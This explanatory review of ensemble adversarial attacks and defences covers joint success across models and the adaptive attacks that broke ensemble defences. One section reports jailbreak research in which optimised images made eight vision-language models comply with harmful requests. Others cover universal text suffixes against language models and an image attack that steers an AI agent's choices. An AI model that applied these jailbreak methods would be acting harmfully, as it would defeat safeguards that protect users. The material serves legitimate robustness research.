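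CWA deals with flatness by first taking a small step that makes the attack worse on the averaged models, then computing its next moves from there. This steers it away from narrow dips where a slight change would undo the attack.

CWA attacks the models one after another to get close to every model's low point. It takes a small step against model 1, computes model 2's gradient at the new position, steps against model 2, and so on. It scales each gradient so that a model with large gradients does not dominate. It then adds the total displacement to the momentum, which it uses to update the image.

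The order of operations matters because of curvature. Take two models with gradients g₁ and g₂ and a small step size β, and leave out the scaling. After the step against model 1, model 2's gradient is about g₂ − βH₂g₁. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total displacement is

−β(g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first term is the update from plain averaging. The second moves the image to where the two gradients have a larger inner product, so later steps conflict less.

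CWA did especially well when the surrogates were of different kinds. The paper used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Against defended models, CWA's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of MI-FGSM with averaged logits. The paper attributes this gap to averaging, which lets the four ordinary networks outweigh the two robust ones.

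An experiment on object detectors measured how well attacks work on the models they were optimised against. Researchers designed patches to paste into many photographs and measured each detector's mean average precision, an accuracy score out of 100. A patch optimised only against YOLOv5 lowered that detector's score to 8.0. Adding YOLOv3 and averaging the two losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5, leaving its score at 19.2. CWA lowered both detectors' scores to below 2.4, which is lower than either single-model patch achieved on its own detector.

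### Changing the weights

An attacker can also give some models more influence than others, instead of changing how the attack moves. AdaEA, the adaptive attack by Chen and colleagues, gives more weight to models whose gradients also work on the rest of the ensemble. For each model, it makes a trial image by stepping along that model's gradient. It then divides every other model's loss on this image by that other model's loss on its own trial image. The average of these ratios is the score of the model whose gradient made the image. AdaEA multiplies the scores by 10 and puts them through a softmax to get the weights, so a model that scores 0.9 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.7.

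AdaEA also compares the models' gradients at each pixel, treating the three colour values as a short vector. Where the average cosine similarity is −0.3 or lower, it sets the combined gradient to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, AdaEA's success rate on held-out models was more than 15 points above SVRE's at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its surrogates were two convolutional networks and two transformers.

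SMER (2024), by Bowen Tang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each surrogate model. According to Wang and colleagues, it perturbs the image using one surrogate at a time, in random order, and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

Min-max weighting favours the model that the attack has not yet fooled. The 2019 paper whose averaging attack fooled four digit classifiers together only 48% of the time proposes it as the remedy. The attacker solves

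min over δ, max over w, of Σ wₖ Lₖ(x + δ),

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The attack alternates between changing the perturbation δ to lower the weighted loss and shifting weight to the models whose losses are highest.

In the cat-and-dog example, the loss for "dog" is 5.0 on model E and 0.13 on each of the others. Suppose all five start with a weight of 20%. The attack adds a tenth of each model's loss to its weight, then subtracts the same amount from all five so that they sum to 1 again. E's weight rises to 59%, and the others fall to 10% each. (A related rule multiplies the weights instead, and also suits attackers who choose at random among several inputs.)

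AdaEA and min-max weighting can thus move the weights in opposite directions. If E's gradient does little to the other models, AdaEA gives E less weight and may fail to fool it. That is acceptable to an attacker who only wants the perturbation to transfer, but not to one who needs joint success. If no perturbation within the budget can fool E, min-max weighting may put most of the weight on E and fail to fool other models that it could have fooled. A penalty for moving too far from equal weights reduces this risk.

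### Do the newer methods beat plain averaging?

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 tests most of these methods under the same conditions. It attacks ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, without a target label, at a budget of 16/255. The published averages combine the four surrogates with nine other models and defences. Separating them gives these averages:

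| Attack | Four attacked models | Nine other models and defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| AdaEA | 99.6% | 52.6% | 67.1% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| SMER | 96.0% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 96.8% | 43.2% | 59.7% |

Wang and colleagues' figures hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weights and gradient regularisation outperform equal weighting. Only AdaEA beats plain averaging, by less than half a percentage point. CWA does clearly worse. It fools ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, so its joint success is at most 87.1%. Plain averaging's joint success must be at least 98.8%, because its failure rates on the four networks add up to only 1.2%.

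The choice of surrogates may explain some of the disagreement with the original papers. CWA's largest gains came from an ensemble that included adversarially trained networks, and AdaEA's came from one that included transformers. The benchmark's surrogates are four ordinary convolutional networks, so there is no unusual model whose influence would be lost in an average. But other tests with convolutional surrogates give yet another ranking. Yang and colleagues found SVRE and SMER 7 to 8 points better than plain averaging, and CWA and AdaEA about level with it.

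The benchmark's best ensemble attack, MBA ("more Bayesian attack"), changes the surrogates instead of the rule for combining them. It samples many variants of each surrogate from a distribution of plausible weights. Its success rate on the nine other models and defences was 63.0%.

The newer methods did much worse with a target label. SVRE succeeded on only 9 to 50% of images across the four networks it attacked, and AdaEA on 0.5 to 78%. AdaEA's score is meant for untargeted attacks, where a gradient that raises the other models' loss is helpful. A targeted attack needs to lower the loss, so the same score would favour the wrong models unless the implementation reversed it.

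### The cost of more models

Plain averaging computes one gradient per model at each step, so computing time should grow in proportion to the number of models. Yang and colleagues timed one slow base attack at 86 minutes per 1,000 images with three surrogates and 114 minutes with four, almost exactly the expected ratio. Memory use grew more slowly, from 12.6 to 14.3 gigabytes. It need not grow much when the attack averages losses, because the attack can process one model at a time and keep only the running sum of the gradients.

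The newer methods need more computation. CWA takes about twice as much per step as MI-FGSM, and SVRE takes nine times as much with the recommended number of trial steps, which is four times the number of models. AdaEA tests every model's trial image on every model, so it needs 16 extra evaluations per step for four models and 400 for twenty.

The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) by Yang and colleagues avoids most of the cost of a large ensemble by using only a few of its models at a time. At each step it picks m surrogates at random from a collection of s, averages their logits and makes an ordinary momentum update. Because the momentum total keeps the earlier gradients, the final perturbation reflects many more models than any single step does. After N steps, the expected number of different models used is

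s · (1 − (1 − m/s)ᴺ).

Ten steps with 4 of 20 models use about 18 of them.

The next table compares the methods, each using four models per step except the one in the last row. Success is the average over eight held-out models and defences at a budget of 16/255, and time is for 1,000 images.

| Attack | Success | Minutes | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, same 4 models | 72.6% | 5.4 | 18.4 |
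| CWA, same 4 | 73.2% | 9.1 | 20.1 |
| AdaEA, same 4 | 73.8% | 88.7 | 19.1 |
| SVRE, same 4 | 79.8% | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| SMER, same 4 | 80.4% | 92.9 | 21.9 |
| SEA, a new 4 of 20 each step | 88.4% | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| Plain averaging, all 20 | 93.2% | about 5 times as many as with 4 | about 5 times as many as with 4 |

SEA gets more than three quarters of the benefit of going from 4 models to 20 and takes almost no extra time. The memory figures are less informative, because plain averaging with four models used between 14.3 and 18.4 gigabytes across equally fast base attacks. SEA's apparent memory saving may therefore have little to do with its design.

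The comparison with CWA, AdaEA, SVRE and SMER is also uneven, because SEA draws on 20 models and the others draw on four. When every attack had the same four surrogates, SEA took less compute but was no more successful, so its advantage in the table comes from having more models. In a harder test with less effective surrogates, plain averaging of all four reached a 45.2% success rate in 5.4 minutes. SEA matched that rate using three surrogates per step, and reached 44.4% in 3.1 minutes using two.

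Drawing models without replacement, so that none repeats until all have been used, works slightly better than independent draws. With 2 of 20 models drawn per step, it raised success from 83.5% to 85.5%, because ten steps cover the whole collection. A scheme that learned which models to choose reached only 83.0%.

SEA needs quick access to the whole collection. The weights of 20 models took up about a fifth of a 24-gigabyte graphics card's memory. If a collection's weights don't fit, the attack must load models during the run, which takes 3.7 seconds per model on average. Loading four new models at each of ten steps would add a little over two minutes.

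Alternating between surrogates can also work when the attacker needs every one of them to make a chosen error. In a targeted attack on four networks, SEA used only two per step, and its success rate on each network was between 98.2% and 100%. Those rates imply that it succeeded on all four at once at least 96.7% of the time.

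## What happens in experiments when more models must be fooled together?

An attacker with white-box access to every model can usually fool a few ordinary models with one perturbation. The attacker fools all the models less often when they were trained to resist attacks, when the input is small, or when the same perturbation must also work on many images. No experiment has yet shown how many models it takes before a perturbation of limited size can no longer fool them all.

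### Sets of three to five image classifiers

Ordinary classifiers are so easy to fool that small experiments reveal little about how success changes as models are added. In *What's in the box?!*, an attack using all four models reduced the accuracy of each to nearly zero. The attack therefore fooled all four at once close to 100% of the time, and adding a fifth or sixth model might have made no visible difference.

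*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* found the same limit with adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, averaging the losses of four such CIFAR-10 classifiers gave the 28% joint success rate mentioned earlier. Min-max weighting raised it to 36%, and the paper's own method reached 38%.

The researchers first tried choosing the weights that made the combined gradient as short as possible, a standard way to find a direction that improves every objective at once. EfficientNet's gradients were four to seven times smaller than the other networks', so it received more than half of the weight. Joint success fell to 25%, lower than with plain averaging. The final method adds a penalty that moves weight from models the attack has already fooled to those it hasn't.

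The choice of architectures made little difference. With averaged losses, joint success was 28% both for four different designs and for four separately trained copies of ResNet-18. With the best method, it was 38% for the different designs and 41% for the copies.

The same paper also measured joint success as the number of models grew. An attack on ResNet-18, MobileNet and EfficientNet fooled all three on 41% of images. The same perturbations fooled those three and VGG-16 on 32% of images, and all four plus a WideResNet on 23%. Perturbations that fool all five therefore exist for at least 23% of images. An attacker who optimised against all five could probably do better, because this attack did not use VGG-16 or the WideResNet.

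A poor search can make fooling several models together look harder than it is. In their 2019 experiment on four digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues raised joint success from 48% to 90% at the same budget by replacing equal weights with min-max weights. Success on the two hardest models rose from 59% and 65% to 93% and 94%, while success on each of the others fell by less than two points. Suitable perturbations therefore existed for at least 90% of the digits, and the search with equal weights missed nearly half of them. When the researchers measured the budget by three other norms, joint success was 69% to 84% with equal weights and 89% to 95% with min-max weights.

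*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* found a similar gap between average and joint success. In tests on linear digit classifiers and deep ImageNet networks, attacks on the averaged output of a set of models reduced their mean accuracy to between 26% and 31%. In both tests, the most resistant model still classified 55% of images correctly, so joint success can't have exceeded 45%.

### One perturbation for many images

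An attack also becomes harder when one perturbation must work on several images. Wang and colleagues divided 10,000 test images into groups of 2, 4, 5 or 10 and looked for one perturbation per group that would make a single network misclassify every image in the group. The table gives their results for two CIFAR-10 networks when the attack averaged the losses.

| Images per group | GoogLeNet: average success | GoogLeNet: whole group | VGG-16: average success | VGG-16: whole group |
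|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 72.5% | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 19.6% | 88.7% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 59.0% | 0.4% | 85.9% | 22.4% |

In eight cases, the rate at which every image in a group succeeds is within one percentage point of what it would be if the images succeeded independently. On GoogLeNet, for example, five independent images with an average success rate of 71.8% would all succeed 0.718⁵ of the time, or 19.1%, and the measured rate is 19.6%. Some smaller networks fit less well. On LeNet, a small digit classifier, all ten images in a group succeeded 4.3% of the time, although ten independent images with an average success rate of 30% would almost never all succeed.

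The four adversarially trained classifiers all erred together on 28% of images, compared with the 5.5% expected if their errors were independent. An image that lies close to one model's decision boundary tends to lie close to the others' too. When the same researchers looked for one perturbation that would fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on every image in a group of four or more, joint success was mostly zero. Adding an image can therefore reduce the attacker's success far more than adding a model.

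Fort found that a single perturbation controlled fewer images as the ensemble it was optimised against grew. He trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, and averaged the logits of some or all of them to form ensembles of different sizes. Against each ensemble, he optimised one perturbation to push each of 128 images to a randomly chosen label. He counted the images that had reached their label after 500 steps, and ran the experiment three times for each ensemble size.

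Fort's formula gives the number of images as log N / log C, where N is the number of regions within reach and C is the number of labels. With ten labels, each image lost therefore means a tenfold reduction in N. Averaging may remove regions that only one network had. But the attack always ran for 500 steps, so it may instead have made slower progress against larger ensembles. Some of the successes are also due to chance, since about 13 of 128 images would land on a randomly assigned label by luck.

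Fort's count includes an image whenever the networks' averaged logits favour its label, even if some of the networks disagree. If every network favours the label, the average does too, so the number of images that fooled all the networks is at most Fort's count.

### One image against eight vision-language models

Fort's ensembles became harder to attack as they grew, but a much larger experiment found no added difficulty when eight models were attacked together. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that take an image and text and answer in text. They looked for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give harmful help. They optimised one image per attack to make the attacked models comply with a set of harmful requests, then tested it on other requests. The language model Claude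 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were.

Every attack optimised against a single model succeeded on that model within 500 gradient steps. The researchers then formed three ensembles of eight models and optimised one image against each ensemble, using 416 requests for optimisation and 104 others for testing. Each image succeeded on all eight models in its ensemble, took about as many steps as an attack on one model, and reached the same loss. However, each step required gradients from all eight models, so the attack took about eight times as much computation.

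The images failed on every model outside the ensemble, even after much longer optimisation. The paper scores each model separately, so it shows that the image worked on all eight models but not how often all eight complied with the same request.

Images did transfer between closely related models. One experiment used a model and eight variants of it, which differed in training data, number of training passes or training procedure. An image built on the original model raised the harmfulness score of variants with extra training data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. The effect was weaker after three passes through the data instead of one, when the image raised the score from about 30% to about 40%.

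The researchers then attacked one, two or eight of the nine models and tested the resulting image on another. Success rose with each increase, and with eight it came close to the maximum. The attacks on two models already used close relatives of the target, so greater similarity alone is unlikely to explain the further gain with eight. The exception was a variant to which no image transferred, even from all eight others. Its training had an additional first stage, which trained only the connection between its vision and language parts.

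### Why the eight models were easy to fool together

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. They compare it with an earlier text attack that optimised 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000. The number of possible texts is at most

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴,

which the paper rounds to 10¹⁰⁰. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, and each value could take 256 levels. That gives

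256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,900,000

possible images, which they round to 10^2,000,000. With so many to choose from, the attack could find one that exploited a separate quirk in each of the eight models. Such an image would be quick to find and would have no reason to work on a ninth model.

This explanation fits the experiment, but we can't predict what an attack will achieve from the size of the input alone. A photograph for an ImageNet classifier also has about 10^360,000 possible versions, yet attacks on several such classifiers often transfer. An attacker's useful freedom may also grow much more slowly than the number of pixels. When Fort varied the resolution of his perturbations, the number of images he could control appeared to grow with the logarithm of the resolution. If so, doubling the width and height quadruples the pixels but adds only a fixed number of controlled images.

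Even so, the two experiments had very different numbers of colour values to adjust per target. Fort's 32-by-32 images have 3,072 values, or 24 for each of the 128 labels. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, eight models shared 786,432 values, or about 98,000 per model. Even if each of the 416 requests counts as a separate target for each model, there are still about 236 values per target. The requests also all needed the same kind of compliant answer, while Fort's images needed unrelated labels. Some of the vision-language models gave harmful answers fairly often even without an attack, so the image had to change their behaviour less.

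The objectives also differed. Schaeffer and colleagues summed the losses of the eight models, so a model that wasn't yet fooled contributed a large share of the gradient. Fort attacked the average of the logits, which gives no extra weight to a network whose output differs from the others. Neither experiment set a fixed perturbation budget. The results don't contradict each other, because Fort's perturbation was already near capacity when he added networks, while eight models left most of the larger image's degrees of freedom unused.

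Other attacks on vision-language models suggest that fooling several together isn't always as easy as it was with those eight. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image to influence which option an AI agent selects on a computer. It reports that the objective was harder to optimise for three models together, so the attack used three times as many steps. If every step used all three models, the attack took about nine times as much computation as an attack on one. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that a single image can work on several models, but that success depends on which models the attacker combines.

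Attackers have much less freedom with text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues appended strings of 30 tokens to harmful requests and searched for strings that worked on as many models as possible. They needed an average of 3.3 strings per request to break a pool of six language models and 5.4 to break a pool of eight. These averages limit how often a single string could have broken the whole pool. With eight models, each request counts as needing at most eight strings, so at most (8 − 5.4)/7 of the requests, or 37%, can have needed only one. The same calculation for six models gives at most 55%.

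This agrees with the idea that, as models are added, short texts stop fooling all of them sooner than large images do, because a short text can be varied in fewer ways. The support is weak because the two pools contained different models and the attack searched by trial and error instead of following gradients. A better search might have found strings that worked on all eight models.

### An experiment that would find the breaking point

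Recent studies still vary the number of models very little. *VisInject* (2026) optimises one image against two, three and four vision-language models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attack larger pools, including 20 digit classifiers at several perturbation budgets, but they keep each pool's size fixed and measure how many inputs are needed to break the pool. No study published by late 2026 appears to have held the perturbation budget fixed, increased the number of models from 1 to 100 or more, and reported joint success at each step.

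Such an experiment is practical with small image classifiers, since researchers have already attacked 30 models at once. It would start with at least 100 trained networks and a set of images that all of them classify correctly. For each image, the attacker would optimise one perturbation against 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 networks, with each set containing the previous one. Researchers would hold the perturbation budget at 8/255, then repeat the experiment at other budgets. Running it once with identical designs and once with mixed designs would show whether diversity changes the breaking point.

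The main difficulty is telling whether an attack failed because the search missed a working perturbation or because none exists. Using nested sets of models helps. If an attack on 50 networks solves an image that the attack on 20 of them missed, the same perturbation also fools those 20, and the researcher can correct their result. More steps, several random starts and min-max weighting would reduce the remaining error. Results from a single method can be misleading even with few models, since success on four digit classifiers was 48% with one method and 90% with another.

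The number of models tested matters because the competing predictions can't be told apart using small sets. For linear classifiers, cosines of 0 and 0.01 give almost the same result at eight models. But a budget of ten margins is enough to fool at most 100 models together if the cosine is 0, and any number if it is 0.01.

The same set-up could test the degrees-of-freedom conjecture. The networks and the budget would stay the same, but the attacker could change only some of the pixels, or would have to change each large block of pixels as a unit. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, joint success should start to fall at a smaller K as the number of independent changes shrinks, and the perturbations that still succeed should transfer better to networks outside the set.

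## Does a defender gain by adding models to an ensemble?

Adding models to an ensemble can protect it well against an attacker who has access to only some of them, but does little against one who has access to them all. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, removed most of the apparent resistance of several published ensembles to attackers with full access.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the defended system still classifies correctly under attack.

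### What must the attacker achieve?

A defender can use several models in at least four ways, each of which sets the attacker a different task:

- Average the outputs. The attacker must shift the average until a wrong label comes out on top.
- Take a vote. One wrong label must collect more votes than the correct one.
- Choose a model at random for each query. A perturbation that fools a third of the models works a third of the time.
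- Give different users different models. The attacker must fool whichever model the victim has.

Some systems combine random selection with aggregation. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a defence that picks several classifiers at random for each input and adds up their probabilities.

An attacker can sometimes fool an ensemble without fooling most of its models. Suppose two of three models give "cat" a logit 2 higher than "dog", and the attacker has pushed the third to give "dog" a logit 6 higher than "cat". A majority vote still gives "cat", and so does averaging the probabilities, which puts "cat" at 59%. But averaging the logits gives "dog", because the third model's lead of 6 is larger than the other two models' combined lead of 4.

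Choosing a model at random for each query helps the defender less if the attacker can try again. A perturbation that fools a third of the models has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten queries.

In theory, a defender gains by adding models if they fail independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate of a majority vote then falls exponentially with the number of members. If an attack fools each member 30% of the time, for example, it defeats a vote of five 16% of the time and a vote of 25 less than 2% of the time. The paper gives a similar bound for weakly correlated members. Independence is plausible when the attacker has built the input against some other model, but much less so when the attacker has every member's gradients and chooses an input that makes the members fail together.

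### Averaging ordinary networks

In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) tested the simplest defence, training ten networks and averaging their probabilities. They attacked the ensemble using either one member's gradient or the average of all ten. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

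| Attack | Single network | Ten networks, gradient of one | Ten networks, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| One step, budget 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| Eight steps, budget 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

The last row shows that the search against all ten models was poor. An attacker who has all ten gradients can always use just one, so the ensemble's true robust accuracy at that budget can't be above 52.3%. Strauss and colleagues suspect that conflicting gradients weakened the search. The attack on all ten was also the weaker one on MNIST, where accuracy was 89% against it and 65% against the one-member attack.

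By then, He and colleagues (2017) had fooled an ensemble of specialist networks and concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) later tested whether varying the members' inputs would help. It studied a defence with 72 possible members, each trained on images transformed in a different way. Adversarial examples transferred 59.7% of the time on average between members whose transformations were reversible, such as rotations or flips, and an attack on a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average.

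With irreversible transformations, such as compression or added noise, the ensemble's accuracy under the same kind of attack was about 50% however the system combined the outputs, and adding models hardly changed it. Liao and colleagues therefore attribute the ensemble's partial robustness to the transformations, not the number of models. The 50% figure may overstate that robustness, because they attacked these ensembles only with examples transferred from a member. Attackers have beaten similar defences by replacing the irreversible step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

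### Training the members to differ

If ordinary networks share too many weaknesses, a defender can train them to have different ones. Four methods became the standard examples.

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) leaves each member's top label unchanged but makes the probabilities of the remaining labels differ between members, so members that err are less likely to choose the same wrong label.

GAL (gradient alignment loss) works on the gradients. It comes from the 2019 paper that gives −1 as the ideal cosine between two models' gradients. According to *TRS* (2021), it adds this penalty to the training loss:

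log Σ exp( cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lⱼ) ), summed over all pairs of members i < j

TRS (transferability reduced smooth) also penalises similar gradients, and it makes each member's loss smoother because gradients that differ at one point are of little use if they change direction a short distance away.

DVERGE, by Huanrui Yang, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues (2020), trains each member on images that exploit the weaknesses of the others:

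1. It takes two training images, such as a cat and a ship.
2. It alters the cat slightly until one member's internal activations resemble its activations for the ship. To a person, the image still shows a cat.
3. It trains the other members to label the altered image "cat".

The models in the ensemble take turns training. Each learns to ignore the features that mislead the others but may still depend on fragile features of its own.

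DVERGE nearly stopped adversarial examples from transferring between ensemble members. With three members and a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3 to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60 to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of GAL's three members.

The same researchers compared ensembles of three, five and eight networks. DVERGE's robust accuracy rose with each increase, against both transferred and white-box attacks, while ADP and GAL improved less clearly. Three networks trained with DVERGE did better than eight trained with ADP or GAL. But the researchers describe DVERGE's robustness to white-box attacks as still quite low, since each network keeps its own weaknesses.

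Adaptive attacks removed most of what was left. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry defeated thirteen published defences, ADP among them, by tailoring an attack to each. Two years later Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA* (2022), identified two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles:

- These defences average probabilities, so the attacker gets almost no gradient from very confident members.
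- Diversity training increases gradient conflict.

Their attack, also called MORA, changes the members' weights at every step according to how easily each one can shift the ensemble's output. It can therefore concentrate on a few members and fool the ensemble without fooling the rest. Against eight-member ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles that averaged logits, it sometimes succeeded while most members were still correct.

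Yu and colleagues tested ensemble defences that averaged probabilities, averaged logits or took a vote. On CIFAR-10, most had a robust accuracy at or near zero within a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, a budget of 0.01 was enough to do this. Most of these ensembles therefore lose any advantage of eight members over three well before the usual budget of 8/255.

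A defender can also combine diversity training with adversarial training. DVERGE tested this with an ensemble of five models. The combination was more accurate on unaltered images and more resistant to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less resistant to white-box attacks with larger perturbations. DVERGE attributes this tradeoff to the limited capacity of networks of a given size, since using some of it to make the models' weaknesses differ leaves less for reducing the number of weaknesses.

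### Giving each user a different model

Low transfer is more useful if the attacker never sees most of the models. *What's in the box?!* proposes training a set of dissimilar models and giving each user one at random. An attacker who buys a copy can study that model but not the others.

The training penalises any step along one model's gradient that raises another model's loss. In a set of three, models trained with this penalty alone classified 86% of each other's adversarial examples correctly, compared with 21% for models trained only to have gradients that point in different directions. Models trained with both penalties reached 96%.

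The next table gives the figures for the attacks mentioned earlier on a set of four models. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, and the figures are averages over the combinations the paper lists.

| Models the attacker used | Accuracy on those models | Accuracy on the models left out | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 93% | 70% |
| 2 | 0% | 95% | 48% |
| 3 | 0% | 98% | 24% |
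| 4 | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |

Accuracy on the models left out even rose slightly as the attacker used more of the others.

The set's average accuracy improves as models are added, mostly because an attacker with one model reaches a smaller share of the users. If adversarial examples never transferred, average accuracy would be at most 1 − 1/M for a set of M models, or 67% for three and 87.5% for eight. The measured values fall further below this limit as the set grows. The table compares two 20-step attacks, a plain one and one that uses momentum and so transfers better.

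| Models in the set | Plain attack: models left out | Plain attack: whole set | Momentum attack: models left out | Momentum attack: whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.8% | 63.9% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 69.6% | 91.1% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 75.1% | 91.8% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 92.3% | 76.9% | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| 7 | 91.1% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 73.2% |
| 8 | 89.9% | 78.7% | 83.7% | 73.2% |

Against the momentum attack, a defender gains nothing by using more than five models, because more adversarial examples transfer between models, which offsets the smaller share of users directly exposed. Training is also harder with more than five models. Penalising every pair at once made the losses fluctuate, so the researchers sampled three models at a time.

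Four adversarially trained models had lower average accuracy in the same tests, 55.6% against the plain attack and 31.5% against the momentum attack. They were also less accurate on unaltered images, at 85% compared with 94%. However, when an attacker targets a model directly, an adversarially trained model classifies about half of the images correctly, while a dissimilar model gets none right.

The dissimilar set's protection therefore depends on keeping its models from the attacker. If all eight models were equally common, an attacker who bought copies at random would need about 22 purchases on average to collect them all. A larger set would make this more expensive but not impossible.

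To help the defender, the models must also differ in which inputs fool them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied digit classifiers on labels from one shared teacher model. An attacker then needed substantially fewer distinct inputs to break 85% of the pool, although the classifiers were about as easy to attack individually as before.

### Choosing a model at random for each query

Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the apparent robustness gain from choosing a model at random came from testing with a badly chosen attack. Random choice had seemed attractive because it takes little compute, since the system runs only one model per query.

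The usual attack follows the gradient of the expected loss, which is the average of the members' losses weighted by how often the system picks each member. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an imaginary classifier whose normal vector is a weighted sum of the members' normal vectors. This classifier may not resemble any member.

Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular normals and margins of 0.8, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. A perturbation aimed straight at either classifier crosses its boundary and defeats the system half the time. A perturbation along the average of the two directions moves the input only 0.71 towards each boundary, so it fools neither classifier. An evaluator who relied on the usual attack, which averages the directions, would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly robust at this budget.

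Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that takes the members one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each member, it finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary and mixes enough of that direction into the perturbation to cross the boundary. It keeps the change only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that when an ensemble's classifiers are all linear and initially correct, ARC fools at least one of them if any perturbation within the budget can, a guarantee the usual attack lacks.

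ARC was tested on pairs of networks trained with boosted adversarial training. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made against the first. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Design | First network alone | Random pair, usual attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
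| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Adding the second network seemed to raise robust accuracy by 9 to 15 points under the usual attack, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points under ARC. The same happened on ImageNet at 4/255, where the single network scored 24.3% and the pair scored 35.9% under the usual attack but 19.5% under ARC.

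The second network seems to have contributed almost nothing. The systems picked the first network about 90% of the time, so if the attacker always fooled the second one, the pair would keep about 90% of the first network's accuracy. The ARC results are all within two points of that figure, and the best policy under ARC was to use the first network every time.

Adding ten random restarts to the usual attack did not reveal the problem, since the objective was still wrong. The attack became slightly less effective on the ResNet-20 pair, with accuracy at 63.0% instead of 61.1%, because a perturbation with a higher expected loss may still fool fewer members.

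Diversity training can reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between networks without preventing a single perturbation from fooling them all. In a set of three DVERGE networks, each classified about 87% of the others' adversarial examples correctly. When the system picked one of the three at random, its accuracy was 43.4% under the usual attack and 14.9% under ARC. For the average to be that low, a single perturbation must have fooled all three networks on at least 55% of the images. An attack on one network isn't designed to fool the others, while ARC searches for perturbations that do.

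### Where do ensemble defences stand now?

*CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, reviewed the conflicting evidence and found it still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a prominent new defence by Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, soon added to the doubts. It builds an ensemble inside one network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and small classifiers make predictions from several of its internal layers. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that no single layer can dominate.

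AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, left this defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tried a series of stronger attacks on 100 test images:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Plain iterative attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
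| Also averaging each gradient over many random draws | 27.5% |
| Also using more draws, further steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best result for each image from two such attacks | 10.9% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. These figures were corrected after a bug in the first version of the evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Most of the drop came from getting around CrossMax and the random noise, which had hidden useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

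Top-ranked defences have been much more stable. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran 17 attacks on the leading CIFAR-10 defences and found their accuracy to be less than one percentage point below AutoAttack's estimate.

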